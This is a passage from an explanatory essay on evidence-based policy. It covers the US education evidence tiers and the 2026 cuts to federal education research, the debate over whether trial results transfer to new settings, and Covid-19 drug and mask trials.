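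Reading Recovery, a program of one-to-one tutoring for first graders, is an example of the difficulty. Education Week (2018) listed it among the innovation fund's successes. In a trial with nearly 7,000 children, the tutored children read considerably better a few months later. A follow-up by some of the same researchers compared children just above and below the cutoff for tutoring, and found that the tutored children had lower reading scores by third and fourth grade. A school that looks only for one successful trial would not learn of this second result, though it is much less certain than the first because the researchers had lost track of many of the children.

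Defenders of the tiers reply that the law sets a minimum and officials can ask for more. *Using evidence to strengthen education investment*, a federal guidance document, advises states and districts to "consider the entire body of relevant evidence", but it is not binding. The Department of Education has been stricter than the statute for its own grants. It counts a single study as strong only if the study covers at least 350 people at more than one site and other good studies have not found harm that outweighs the benefit. These rules address small studies and contradictory results, but they cover only some of the money.

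### Can small providers afford the evidence?

A small charity with a good program may not have enough money or clients for a trial. If funding goes to organizations that already have trials, the charity will never catch up. The lowest tiers are meant to prevent this, and the innovation fund let grantees pay for evaluations out of their grants. The fund also spent $25 million on expert help for evaluators. Twenty-one Development grantees had planned evaluations that could not have met the Clearinghouse's standards. With this help, 14 of them improved their designs enough that their evaluations could meet the standards.

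Trials can also be cheap when the outcome is already recorded, as with the unpaid court fines in Britain. But Education Week (2018) reported that existing data were of little use to many of the innovation fund's projects, partly because some states did not test subjects such as science every year.

Even with this support, size seems to matter. The Social Innovation Research Center found that strong outside organizations that worked with schools did better with their grants than districts that acted largely alone. The organizations may have run better programs, in which case the tiers rewarded the right people. But they may also have been better at recruiting schools and managing studies, and we can't separate these two explanations by looking at a rating.

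### What remains after the 2025 cuts

In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, began canceling the contracts of the Institute of Education Sciences. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on the cuts in December 2026. According to Higher Ed Dive's *Shrinking of Education Department research arm puts mission at risk, GAO says* (2026), the institute canceled 108 contracts worth about $791 million. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Cuts Nearly 90% of Federal Education Research Staff* (2026) gives a figure of $136 million, which counts only money that the institute had committed and then withdrew. The institute's staff fell from 192 to 22 in a year, and its two research centers opened no new grant competitions for 17 months.

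Some of the work has resumed. The institute has put money back into 32 of the canceled contracts, although some of those payments may be legal settlements. In August 2026 it announced new research grants on a narrower range of topics. But Education Week's *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows* (2026) reports that in late September the institute still had not replaced the contractor that organized expert review of applications. Congress had kept funding the institute at about $790 million a year, but the institute began the 2027 fiscal year with $687 million unspent. In November 2026 a federal judge called the written record behind the layoffs "paper-thin" but ruled that the court could not reverse them.

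The cuts did not change the tiers in the education law, which only Congress can amend. The home visiting and Family First standards are also still law, and another department, Health and Human Services, administers them. The cuts did the most damage to the supply of new studies and the public review of them. Goldhaber and Wong (2026) argue in *Why Local Control Over Education Won't Work Without Federal Support* that local leaders cannot build a system for producing and reviewing studies alone, and need one to tell research from marketing. The administration's own adviser largely agreed about its value. In a report described in Chalkbeat's *DOGE smashed federal education research* (2026), she credited the institute with making education research more rigorous but complained that schools had not used enough of its work.

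In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Education proposed new definitions of strong and moderate evidence for federal education grants. The definitions closely follow the statute's wording and leave out the requirements for 350 people, more than one site and no harm that outweighs the benefits. Clearinghouse ratings would become one of three ways to show that a study qualifies. Expert reviewers could instead judge the study themselves, or the department could accept the verdict of an outside organization with a rigorous and public process. Gordon (2026), in *Overview & FAQs of USED's Proposed Changes*, says this would reduce the Clearinghouse's role without eliminating it.

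One practical argument for the change is that a depleted Clearinghouse may take a long time to review a new study. But if several organizations can review studies, applicants have a reason to look for the most lenient one, and dropping the requirement about harm would strengthen the objection about a single old trial. Education Week's *The Future of Education Research* (2026) reported that the proposal drew at least 5,510 comments, most of them critical. The department said it intended to finish the rule in late 2026.

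Many critics worried more about another part of the proposal, which would let the department end a grant "for convenience", however well the work was going. Grants from sources like the innovation fund pay for both a program and its evaluation, so officials could stop a trial before anyone learned its result.

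## Will a result found in one place hold in another?

Under American education law, a reading program can count as having "strong" evidence because of one trial in another state. Officials who adopt it are assuming that it will also work for their own pupils. Researchers distinguish internal validity, which is how far a study gives the true effect for the people and setting studied, from external validity, which is how far the result holds for other people, places, times or scales. Random assignment protects internal validity but adds nothing to external validity. A panel using GRADE can lower its rating of the evidence for "indirectness" when the settings differ, but the lower rating doesn't provide an estimate of the effect in the new setting.

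*Evidence-Based Policy*, a 2012 book by the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, is about this problem. Two of its main cases are a nutrition program and a cut in class sizes.

### Feeding children in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

In the 1980s the Indian state of Tamil Nadu began a program for malnourished children that combined extra food, health care and lessons for mothers on feeding them. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, reports that it covered about half of the state, with a rural population of about 9 million. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall in those areas to this and other nutrition programs. Nobody had assigned villages to the program at random, so this estimate was less secure than one from a good randomized trial, but few people doubted that the program had worked.

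In the 1990s the World Bank helped Bangladesh set up a similar project. Local women weighed children under two every month, gave extra food to malnourished children and pregnant women, and advised mothers on feeding. After six years, Save the Children UK compared areas with and without the project and found malnutrition equally common in both, although mothers in the project areas knew more about nutrition.

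The World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?* (2005) tried to find out why. Its evaluators matched the project's children with similar children from a national survey and again found little effect on growth. Then they checked each step between the advice and the child's weight. The project had aimed its advice at mothers, but in rural Bangladesh men do the shopping. Only 17 percent of married women in male-headed households were responsible for decisions about daily purchases, and only 10 percent of those who lived with their mother-in-law. Some of the extra food also replaced a child's usual meals, and Cartwright explains that families often gave the child's normal share to somebody else.

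Mothers' lack of control over food was only one of the project's problems. Many mothers also had too little money or time to follow the advice. The rules for choosing children excluded some who were malnourished, and many mothers whose children received food said nobody had advised them. Mistakes like these could have weakened the project anywhere, including Tamil Nadu. The evaluators calculated that giving rice to families with children would have saved lives at about half the cost.

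### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

The evidence for smaller classes came from Tennessee's STAR project (Student/Teacher Achievement Ratio), a trial that ran from 1985 to 1989. It randomly assigned more than 11,000 children, and their teachers, in 79 schools to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils, regular classes of 22 to 25, or regular classes with a teaching aide. The economist Alan Krueger later calculated that children in small classes were about 4 percentile points ahead after their first year, or around 0.2 standard deviations. The aides made little difference.

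In 1996 California offered schools $650 a year for each pupil in kindergarten through third grade who was in a class of 20 or fewer. Classes had averaged nearly 30, and most districts joined within months. They needed thousands of extra teachers immediately. Within two years the share of teachers in these grades who lacked full credentials rose from about 2 percent to more than 12 percent. The shortage was worst in schools with many poor children, because experienced teachers could move to openings elsewhere. Schools also ran out of rooms and held classes in libraries, music rooms and portable buildings.

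So many schools joined so quickly that evaluators had no good comparison group. The state's official evaluators at first found that third graders in smaller classes scored less than 0.1 standard deviations higher, and later concluded that they could not tell how much of the general rise in scores was due to class size. In 2009 Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin compared successive groups of third graders as class sizes changed. They estimated that ten fewer pupils per class raised mathematics scores by about 0.1 standard deviations and reading scores by somewhat less. But in some schools with mostly Black pupils, the arrival of new and uncertified teachers canceled part or all of the gain.

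Smaller classes therefore probably helped in California too, if the teacher was equally good. The 79 schools in Tennessee could hire a few more teachers without affecting the supply, but California's program covered a whole state and used up the supply of good teachers it needed. In Bangladesh, by contrast, a condition that the program needed was missing from the start. California's classes of 20 were also still bigger than the small classes in Tennessee, which may account for some of the smaller effect.

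### "It worked there" and "it will work here"

A good trial can establish that a program worked somewhere. Cartwright complains that people who promote trials slide from this to the claim that the program works in general, and then to the claim that it will work for us. Both of these broader claims need evidence that the trial doesn't supply.

She explains the gap with a simple equation for the outcome Y of a person u:

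Y(u) = a(u) + b(u) × X(u) + W(u)

X is the program, W is the contribution of other causes, and a is the person's starting level. If X is 1 for people in the program and 0 for everyone else, a trial estimates the average of b. But b is rarely fixed, because it depends on what Cartwright calls support factors, the other things that must be in place for the program to have an effect. Striking a match, for example, lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen.

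Suppose, using invented weights, that advising a mother adds 500 grams to her child's weight if she decides what food the family buys, and nothing if she doesn't. The average gain will be 400 grams where 80 percent of mothers decide, and 85 grams where 17 percent do. The advice works the same way in both places, but even perfect trials would produce different average gains.

A list of support factors can still mislead if it describes them too narrowly. The planners in Bangladesh may have believed that teaching *mothers* and supplying food improves nutrition. Cartwright suggests that the two places shared a more abstract principle, that it helps to teach *whoever buys and serves the food*, if that person puts the child's interests first and the child really eats more. Mothers fitted this description well enough in Tamil Nadu, but following the principle in Bangladesh would have meant teaching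 fathers and mothers-in-law as well.

The guide American schools received in 2003 told them to look for trials in "school settings similar to yours". Cartwright thinks this advice is vague, because schools can be similar in many ways that make no difference. She also thinks it is wasteful, because officials should try to create conditions like those of the people the program helped most, rather than reproduce the whole mix of conditions behind the trial's average.

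Some support factors are easy to check. Mexico's Progresa program paid mothers who took their children to clinics and kept them in school. After a successful trial, about thirty countries adopted similar payments. Santiago Levy, who designed Progresa, warned that the program would fail in many places that wanted it, in some cases because families there had no clinic to go to.

### Deaton and Cartwright's argument

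Angus Deaton, an economist who won the Nobel prize in 2015, joined Cartwright to make the broader case against giving trials a special status in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018). They accept that randomization gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect with very few assumptions. But this is an advantage only for estimating the effect among the people in the trial, who are often simply those the researchers could recruit. They conclude that "credibility in estimation can lead to incredibility in use". Predicting an effect anywhere else requires the knowledge of causes that the trial allowed researchers to do without.

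Repeating the trial doesn't necessarily solve this. They borrow an example from Bertrand Russell, in which a chicken learns from long experience that the farmer brings food every morning, but one morning he wrings its neck. A randomized trial of the farmer's visits would have misled the chicken just as badly, because it still wouldn't have understood why the farmer was feeding it.

A program can also change its own surroundings as it grows, as California's did. Deaton and Cartwright imagine a trial in which a new way of using fertilizer raises cocoa harvests. Suppose farmers in the trial grow 20 percent more cocoa and sell it at the usual price, so they earn 20 percent more. If every cocoa farmer in the world does the same, the extra supply may push the price down by 30 percent. Each farmer's income will then fall by 16 percent (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). The trial correctly measured the effect on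 harvests, but the price stayed constant during it, so an official needs a model of the cocoa market to predict incomes if the method spreads.

They still think trials are useful. A donor may only want to know whether a project worked for the people it served, and a trial can show that. A trial can also refute a general theory or show that something is possible. Its result can also be one number in a larger calculation. For example, RAND's health insurance experiment gave some families free care for only a few years, and they might have hurried to get treatment before it ended. In 1975 Kenneth Arrow showed how to correct for this. Suppose free care raises visits by 10 during the experiment and lowers them by 3 afterward, because people have brought some visits forward. Standard economic theory implies that the effect of today's price on tomorrow's visits equals the effect of tomorrow's price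 on today's visits. If care were going to stay free, people would therefore make about 3 fewer visits now, and the permanent effect would be 10 − 3 = 7. The correction requires a theory and records from after the experiment, as well as the trial's results. It made little difference in the RAND experiment, because short-run and long-run responses turned out to be similar.

Deaton and Cartwright are right that a trial alone cannot justify a prediction about another place, and few trialists would deny it. They are less helpful on how much to trust a prediction when the relevant causes are only partly understood, as is usual.

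### Adjusting a result for a new population

Sometimes researchers know how two populations differ and can correct for the difference. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such a correction is legitimate. They noted that writers on the subject mostly list "threats", reasons why a result might not carry over, and seldom state the assumptions under which it would.

In their simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If x is the treatment, y the outcome and z an age group, the transport formula is:

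P(y | do(x)) in New York = Σ [P(y | do(x), z) in Los Angeles × P(z) in New York]

The term do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it. Researchers take the trial result for each age group, weight it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the weighted results. The same weights apply to the treated and untreated results, so they also apply to the difference between them.

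Suppose that a treatment prevents 2 cases of an illness per 100 younger adults and 10 per 100 older adults. If 70 percent of adults in Los Angeles are younger, the trial's overall result will be:

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 cases prevented per 100

If only 40 percent of adults in New York are younger, the prediction for New York is:

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 cases prevented per 100

This is correct only if people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities. Now suppose that the treatment helps older adults only if a nurse checks on them at home. It prevents 20 cases per 100 among those with a nurse and none among those without. Half of the older adults in Los Angeles have a nurse, which is why their average was 10, but nobody recorded this. In New York only 10 percent have one, so the treatment prevents just 2 cases per 100 older adults. The true effect there is:

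0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 2 cases prevented per 100

Adjusting for age moved the prediction in the wrong direction, from 4.4 to 6.8, because New York had more of the people whom the treatment could no longer help.

If the researchers had recorded who had a nurse, they could have used the formula again with nurses as well as age. But if everyone in Los Angeles had a nurse, they could not have learned from the trial how the effect differs without one, since there would have been nobody to compare. Deaton and Cartwright similarly point out that reweighting can't correct for conditions that are the same for everyone in a trial, such as the climate or the rate of inflation.

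Even a difference that researchers have measured may not call for an adjustment. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, nobody records age, but the researchers know how well people speak the language, which tends to improve with age. They find that New Yorkers speak it better. If this is because New Yorkers are older, the effect may well differ, but if they are the same age and learned the language sooner, the effect will be the same and reweighting would be a mistake. The data could look identical in both cases, so researchers have to know *why* the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim represent that knowledge in diagrams that mark where the causes might differ. Researchers can then work out mathematically whether the result carries over and what else they must measure. But drawing the right diagram requires knowledge of the causes, and as Deaton and Cartwright point out, avoiding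 the need for such knowledge was one of the main reasons for running a trial.

### How much do results vary?

These difficulties would matter little if most programs had roughly the same effect everywhere. In a 2020 paper, the economist Eva Vivalt tested whether they do, using about 15,000 results from 635 studies of 20 kinds of development program. She examined how well the result of one study would predict the result of another study of the same kind of program and the same outcome. For a typical pair of program and outcome, the prediction had the right sign about 61 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for a coin toss.

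This figure somewhat understates how well results can be predicted, because a program whose true effects are close to zero will easily produce both positive and negative results. The direction of the effect is easier to predict for payments like Progresa's. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of their effect on school attendance from Vivalt's database, and 25 of them were positive. But the 29 estimates ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. An official could reasonably expect such payments to get more children into school, but could not tell from these figures whether they would do so more cheaply than another program.

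Vivalt also found that programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she allowed for the size of the study. Governments may take on different programs, or work in different places, than academics and charities do, so this comparison can't show that government management caused the difference. A trial in Kenya provided stronger evidence. An earlier trial there had found that children learned more when their school hired an extra teacher on a short contract, and the government planned to hire 18,000 such teachers. Tessa Bold and colleagues randomly assigned 192 schools to three groups. The charity World Vision ran the scheme in one group, the Ministry of Education ran it in another, and the third received no extra teacher. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and did not rise measurably in the government's.

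The contracts were the same, so the difference probably came from how the two organizations ran the scheme and how teachers saw them. The ministry often paid salaries late. The teachers' union was also campaigning to give the government's contract teachers permanent jobs, and teachers who expected to get them had less reason to worry about renewal. The result is strong evidence that who runs a program can decide whether it works, though it comes from one country and one reform. The study also shows that researchers can test the effect of a change of setting by randomizing it.

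Nudges, small changes such as a reworded letter or a reminder, at first seem to show an even larger loss of effect. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) collected 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two American "nudge units", one of them the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team. On average the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in nudge trials published in academic journals.

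But the nudge units had handed over all their trials, including the disappointing ones, while journals tend to publish successes. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70 percent of the gap. Differences between the nudges themselves explained most of the rest. Much of the apparent failure to transfer therefore came from exaggerated published results. Officials who see a program's effect shrink as it spreads should consider this possibility before they look for a missing support factor.

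### What the trialists reply

Guido Imbens, an econometrician who shared the Nobel prize in 2021, has answered Deaton's criticisms more than once. He accepts that a trial's result may not hold elsewhere, but points out that the same is true of an observational study. If an observational study in one town is also biased, an official in another town has to worry about both the bias and whether the result will carry over. Imbens would rather start with a result that is reliable for the place studied.

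Deaton and Cartwright agree that no kind of study carries over automatically, but they reply that an observational study can often use administrative records to cover the very population the official cares about, sometimes all of it. The official may then have to choose between a possibly biased study of that population and an unbiased study of a different one. In 2015 Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur checked which did better for several development policies, including small loans to poor households. They used the trial result from each place as the benchmark, and compared it with simple observational estimates from the same place and with trial results from elsewhere. The local observational estimates were usually closer. This is a problem for any ranking that always puts trials first. But the comparison covered only a few policies, and LaLonde's job-training comparison shows that local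 observational estimates can also be badly wrong.

Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster, who both worked at J-PAL, think that officials do not have to choose. In *The Generalizability Puzzle* (2017), they recommend breaking a program into steps and using different evidence for each:

1. What is the theory behind the program? Officials should set out what people must do or believe at each stage.
2. Do local conditions fit the theory? Existing surveys or a few weeks of interviews can often answer this.
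3. How strong is the evidence that people in general change their behavior in the way the theory requires? Here trials from other countries are useful, even if they tested somewhat different programs.
4. Can a local organization carry the program out well?

They applied this to a program that had worked in Kenya, where researchers told teenage girls that older men were much more likely than boys to have HIV. In a randomized trial, pregnancies fell by 28 percent, mainly because fewer girls had older partners. When officials in Rwanda considered the idea, J-PAL first asked Rwandan girls what they believed. Most already knew that older men were riskier, and many greatly overestimated how many were infected, so accurate figures might have made older men seem safer. J-PAL concluded, without a new trial, that the program was unlikely to help. Nobody has tested that conclusion, but it was clearly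 better supported than a guess based on the average effect in Kenya.

Repeated trials can also show which conditions matter. Pratham, the charity behind the Indian tutoring trial, wanted government teachers to use its method of grouping children by what they could already do. In two states it gave teachers training and materials, but trials found little or no benefit, because most teachers kept following the official curriculum. In Haryana, schools then set aside an hour a day for the method and supervisors checked that teachers used it. Language scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's own staff and volunteers ran short learning camps in government schools, and scores rose by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, who described the sequence in 2017, could use the failures to work out what to change next. The whole process took more than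 ten years and involved an unusually persistent charity and several sets of funders.

In a later essay, *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, Deaton wrote that supporters and critics of trials had learned from each other, "at least to an extent". They now agree that officials need a theory of why a program works and local facts to check it against, but they still disagree about how often such theories are good enough to rely on. A checklist like Bates and Glennerster's helps only if somebody thinks to ask about the right condition. California's officials could have counted the available teachers, but it was harder for an outsider to guess that mothers-in-law were important in Bangladesh. Cartwright says that Howard White, the World Bank's lead evaluator, learned this by reading anthropologists.

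## What did the Covid-19 pandemic show about relying on trials?

When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, doctors had no proven treatment for it and governments had little research on how to slow it. Within months, a British trial had reliably shown whether several drugs worked. Researchers ran far fewer trials of masks and other public precautions than of drugs, and people still disagree about what those trials mean.

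### The RECOVERY trial

RECOVERY (Randomised Evaluation of Covid-19 Therapy) began recruiting patients nine days after its organizers submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. Between March 19 and June 8, 2020, it randomized 11,303 patients, about a tenth of everyone hospitalized with Covid in Britain.

Buccheri, James and colleagues (2025), in *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, attribute this speed to minimizing extra work for hospital staff. Staff trained themselves in 20 minutes and gave patients a three-page leaflet. They filled in a one-page online form at the start and another when the patient died, went home or reached 28 days. The researchers took most other information from existing health service records. Patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug, but this matters less when the main outcome is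 death than when patients report their own symptoms.

One of the drugs was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that reduces inflammation. In severe Covid the immune system can damage the lungs, which was a reason to give steroids, but they might also help the virus to survive. Many guidelines advised against them, while Chinese guidelines recommended them for severe cases. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) reported these deaths within 28 days:

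| Care when the patient entered the trial | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care | Rate ratio (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| On oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| Neither | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |
| All patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |

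The ratios are adjusted for age because the dexamethasone group happened to be about a year older. After adjustment, the drug prevented about one death for every 8 patients on ventilators and one for every 24 on oxygen. It did not help patients who needed neither, and may have harmed them. This pattern suggests steroids help once inflammation is doing more damage than the virus, but nobody could have calculated the balance between the two beforehand. British hospitals adopted the treatment on June 16, the day the researchers announced the result.

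Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, had looked more promising. Its relative chloroquine acted against the virus in laboratory dishes, though only at concentrations higher than those measured in the blood of people taking it for malaria. Some observational studies of hydroxychloroquine also reported a benefit. The FDA authorized emergency use in March 2020. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* cites a group of 1,376 New York hospital patients, 59 percent of whom received hydroxychloroquine that spring. In RECOVERY, Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) found that 421 of 1,561 patients on the drug died (27.0 percent), compared with 790 of 3,155 with usual care (25.0 percent). The investigators stopped assigning patients to the drug on June 5, and the FDA withdrew its authorization ten days later.

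Other researchers can't always copy RECOVERY. *Additional consensus recommendations for conducting complex innovative trials of oncology agents* points out that the Covid trials had a sudden supply of patients, staff reassigned from other work, mostly familiar drugs, and an outcome that took only 28 days to measure.

### Failing to find an effect and finding that there is none

*Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* reports that six other randomized trials of steroids for Covid found no difference in deaths. Those results should not count against RECOVERY, because a small trial can miss a real benefit. Suppose a trial with 100 patients in each group found 23 deaths with dexamethasone and 26 with usual care, close to RECOVERY's rates. The margin of error would run from about 15 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 9 more, so the researchers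 could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the drug saves lives.

The hydroxychloroquine result was also not statistically significant, but doctors can learn much more from it. The ratio of death rates was 1.09, with a margin of error from 0.97 to 1.23. The drug might have raised deaths by as much as 23 percent, but it is unlikely to have lowered them by more than 3 percent. Doctors could therefore conclude that it had no worthwhile effect on deaths among hospital patients. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland drew this distinction in a 1995 article, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". A trial provides evidence of absence only if its margin of error excludes every effect large enough to matter, so somebody has to decide how large an effect must be to matter.

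*The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine*, published in 2025, tested the same drug in people who were ill at home and at higher risk of complications. It found no evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions or deaths, but regulators had closed the hydroxychloroquine part early and there were too few of either to rule out a benefit. People on the drug reported feeling better two days sooner. However, they knew they were taking it, only about half of the participants had a Covid test, and only about a tenth of those tests were positive.

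### Two trials of masks

In the spring of 2020, researchers in Denmark recruited 6,024 adults and advised half of them to wear a surgical mask outside the home. Few other Danes were wearing masks. After a month, 42 people in the mask group (1.8 percent) and 53 in the other group (2.1 percent) had been infected. NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures* gives a margin of error from a 46 percent reduction in infections to a 23 percent increase.

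The trial's designers wanted to know whether masks would halve infections, and the result makes that unlikely. The American College of Physicians, which publishes the journal where the trial appeared, said the trial weakly supported smaller degrees of protection and could not rule out that masks had no effect. The upper end of the margin is the same as for hydroxychloroquine in RECOVERY, but the lower end is a 46 percent reduction instead of a 3 percent reduction. The trial also measured only whether masks protected their wearers, not whether they protected others from an infected wearer.

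Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, randomly assigned whole villages, so their results could include protection of others. Their trial covered 600 villages in Bangladesh and more than 340,000 adults. Half of the villages received free masks, instructions, encouragement from local leaders, and reminders from promoters in public places. Proper mask-wearing was 42.3 percent in these villages, compared with 13.3 percent in the others. About 9 percent fewer people in the mask villages had both Covid symptoms and antibodies to the virus, with a margin from 18 percent fewer to no difference.

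The benefit was clearest in villages given surgical masks and among older people. The estimate for cloth masks was too imprecise to show whether they helped. People in the mask villages also kept farther apart, which may account for some of the reduction.

Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht raised a more serious doubt in a reanalysis. Field staff knew which villages were getting masks and had enrolled more people there than in the comparison villages. The number of cases was nearly the same in both groups, so the lower rate in the mask villages came mostly from their higher enrollment. If staff had been more thorough in those villages, the apparent benefit could be partly or wholly false. Random assignment could not prevent this, because the problem arose after assignment.

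### The Cochrane review

In January 2023 Cochrane updated its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. Cochrane's *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (2023) summarizes 78 randomized trials, many of them about influenza. The reviewers pooled the trials that compared masks with no masks in the community:

| Outcome | Trials | Participants | Risk ratio (margin of error) |
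|---|---|---|---|
| Illness resembling flu or Covid | 9 | 276,917 | 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) |
| Infection confirmed by a laboratory | 6 | 13,919 | 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) |

Many commentators said that masks don't work. Tom Jefferson, the review's lead author, told an interviewer there was no evidence they made any difference. That March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called the commentators' reading "inaccurate and misleading" in Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023). She said the review had examined whether *promoting* masks slows the spread of viruses, and the results were inconclusive. She added that it could not show whether wearing a mask reduces a person's risk.

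The margins support her on the first point, since the one for confirmed infections runs from 28 percent fewer to 42 percent more. But readers had some excuse for misreading the review, because its summary said both that its authors were "uncertain" and that masks "probably" make little or no difference to confirmed infections. Soares-Weiser apologized for wording that was open to misinterpretation and asked the authors to change it. In June 2024, after discussions with them, Cochrane announced that it was no longer seeking changes.

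### Wearing a mask and being told to wear one

Laboratory tests of how well a mask filters particles don't show what will happen if a government hands out masks, because people may wear them loosely, take them off to eat, or catch the virus at home. A trial of mask promotion includes all of this, so it is the right way to test a campaign but a poor way to measure how well the mask itself works.

Suppose that a mask halves the wearer's risk and does nothing for anyone else, and that 100 people in a village of 1,000 would catch the virus without masks. If 13.3 percent wear masks, as in the comparison villages in Bangladesh, about 93 people will catch it. If 42.3 percent do, as in the villages with the mask campaign, about 79 will. The campaign would then cut infections by only about 15 percent. Cochrane's margin of error for illness extends to a 16 percent reduction. If the other trials changed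 behavior by a similar amount, the pooled result is consistent both with masks halving the wearer's risk and with masks doing nothing.

Observational studies can compare people who actually wore masks with people who didn't, but they run the usual risk of confounding. According to *Association between face mask use and risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, most such studies link masks to fewer infections. That study instead found more infections among mask wearers in Norway, perhaps because people at greater risk were more likely to wear a mask. *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies for the Prevention of SARS-CoV-2*, a 2025 review of studies in everyday settings, concluded that masks and mask policies help. But people who wear masks may also avoid crowds, which could bias all the studies in the same way.

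A Norwegian trial published in 2024, after the Cochrane review, found somewhat stronger evidence for masks. Runar Solberg and colleagues asked about half of 4,647 adults to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks. Of those asked, 8.9 percent reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2 percent of the others. The difference was larger than chance would readily explain, but participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, so their expectations could have influenced the result.

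### Did the ranking of evidence delay precautions?

Trisha Greenhalgh, a British doctor who had written a popular textbook on evidence-based medicine, became a leading critic of how others applied it to Covid, writing in an essay that its principles had been "naïvely over-applied". In *Adapt or die* (2022), Greenhalgh, Fisman and colleagues argue that trials and meta-analyses suit simple questions in stable conditions, but have serious limitations when a new virus is disrupting many parts of society at once. They want reviewers to give more weight to mechanistic evidence, including evidence from engineering and the social sciences.

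Their main example is how the virus spreads. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that Covid was not airborne. It said the virus traveled mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground, so people should wash their hands and keep their distance. If the virus also floats in much smaller particles, ventilation and close-fitting masks matter more. Early evidence of airborne spread came from a choir practice in Washington State that month, where one singer probably infected 52 of the 60 others.

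In 2021 a review led by Carl Heneghan, the director of Oxford's CEBM, concluded that researchers could not be sure about airborne spread because they had recovered so little live virus from air samples. Greenhalgh and several colleagues replied that live virus is hard to collect from air without destroying it, and that outbreaks, animal experiments and studies of buildings all indicated that the virus was airborne. The World Health Organization did not plainly say so until December 2021.

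Greenhalgh was right about how the virus spreads. But CEBM puts randomized trials first for questions about what an intervention does, such as a treatment or a screening test, not for questions about how a disease spreads. The mistake was to demand one kind of direct proof and treat its absence as a reason for doubt. The ranking doesn't fully explain the delay either, because the droplet theory was itself a belief about a mechanism, and experts had held it for decades on weak evidence.

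The critics have a stronger case for precautions that do little harm if they turn out not to help, such as opening a window. *Face masks and COVID-19* made a similar case in 2020, arguing that masks were worth wearing even if they protected people imperfectly. In an epidemic, even a small effect can matter because it compounds. If 100 infected people each infect an average of 1.1 others, and so on, the tenth round will have about 259 new cases. If a precaution cuts that average by 10 percent, to 0.99, the tenth round will have about 90. The Danish trial was far too small to detect a 10 percent reduction, so its result was no reason to reject masks.

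### Could researchers have run more trials?

Alasdair Munro, a British pediatrician who replied to Greenhalgh's group, drew the opposite lesson. He argues in *The Pandemic Evidence Failure* that basic questions about masks and school closures remained open because too many people thought trials unnecessary or unethical. Confidence in mechanisms had also misled people, encouraging doctors to use hydroxychloroquine and health agencies to recommend cloth masks that experts later dismissed as barely worthwhile. He thinks complexity makes trials more necessary, since people's behavior can cancel out an effect that looks certain in a laboratory.

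Matthews (2021), in *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, similarly complained that leading American scientists had applied a double standard by insisting on trials for hydroxychloroquine but not for masks. But hydroxychloroquine can disturb the heartbeat, while a mask is unlikely to injure anyone, so it is reasonable to ask for less evidence before recommending masks. That difference is a reason to act sooner, but not to avoid a trial afterward.

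Supporters of masks often reply that such trials are impractical or unethical. *COVID-19 false dichotomies and a comprehensive review of the evidence* objects to leaving a comparison group without masks when other evidence suggests that masks help. In Bangladesh, though, people in the comparison villages were not part of the campaign but were free to wear masks.

Munro's best example is a trial in English schools. In the spring of 2021, pupils who had been in contact with an infected person normally had to stay at home for ten days. Researchers randomly assigned 201 schools either to keep this rule or to let contacts attend if they tested negative each day. Symptomatic infections were 0.96 times as common with daily testing, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22. An increase of more than 22 percent was therefore unlikely, which was useful to officials who wanted to keep children in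 school.

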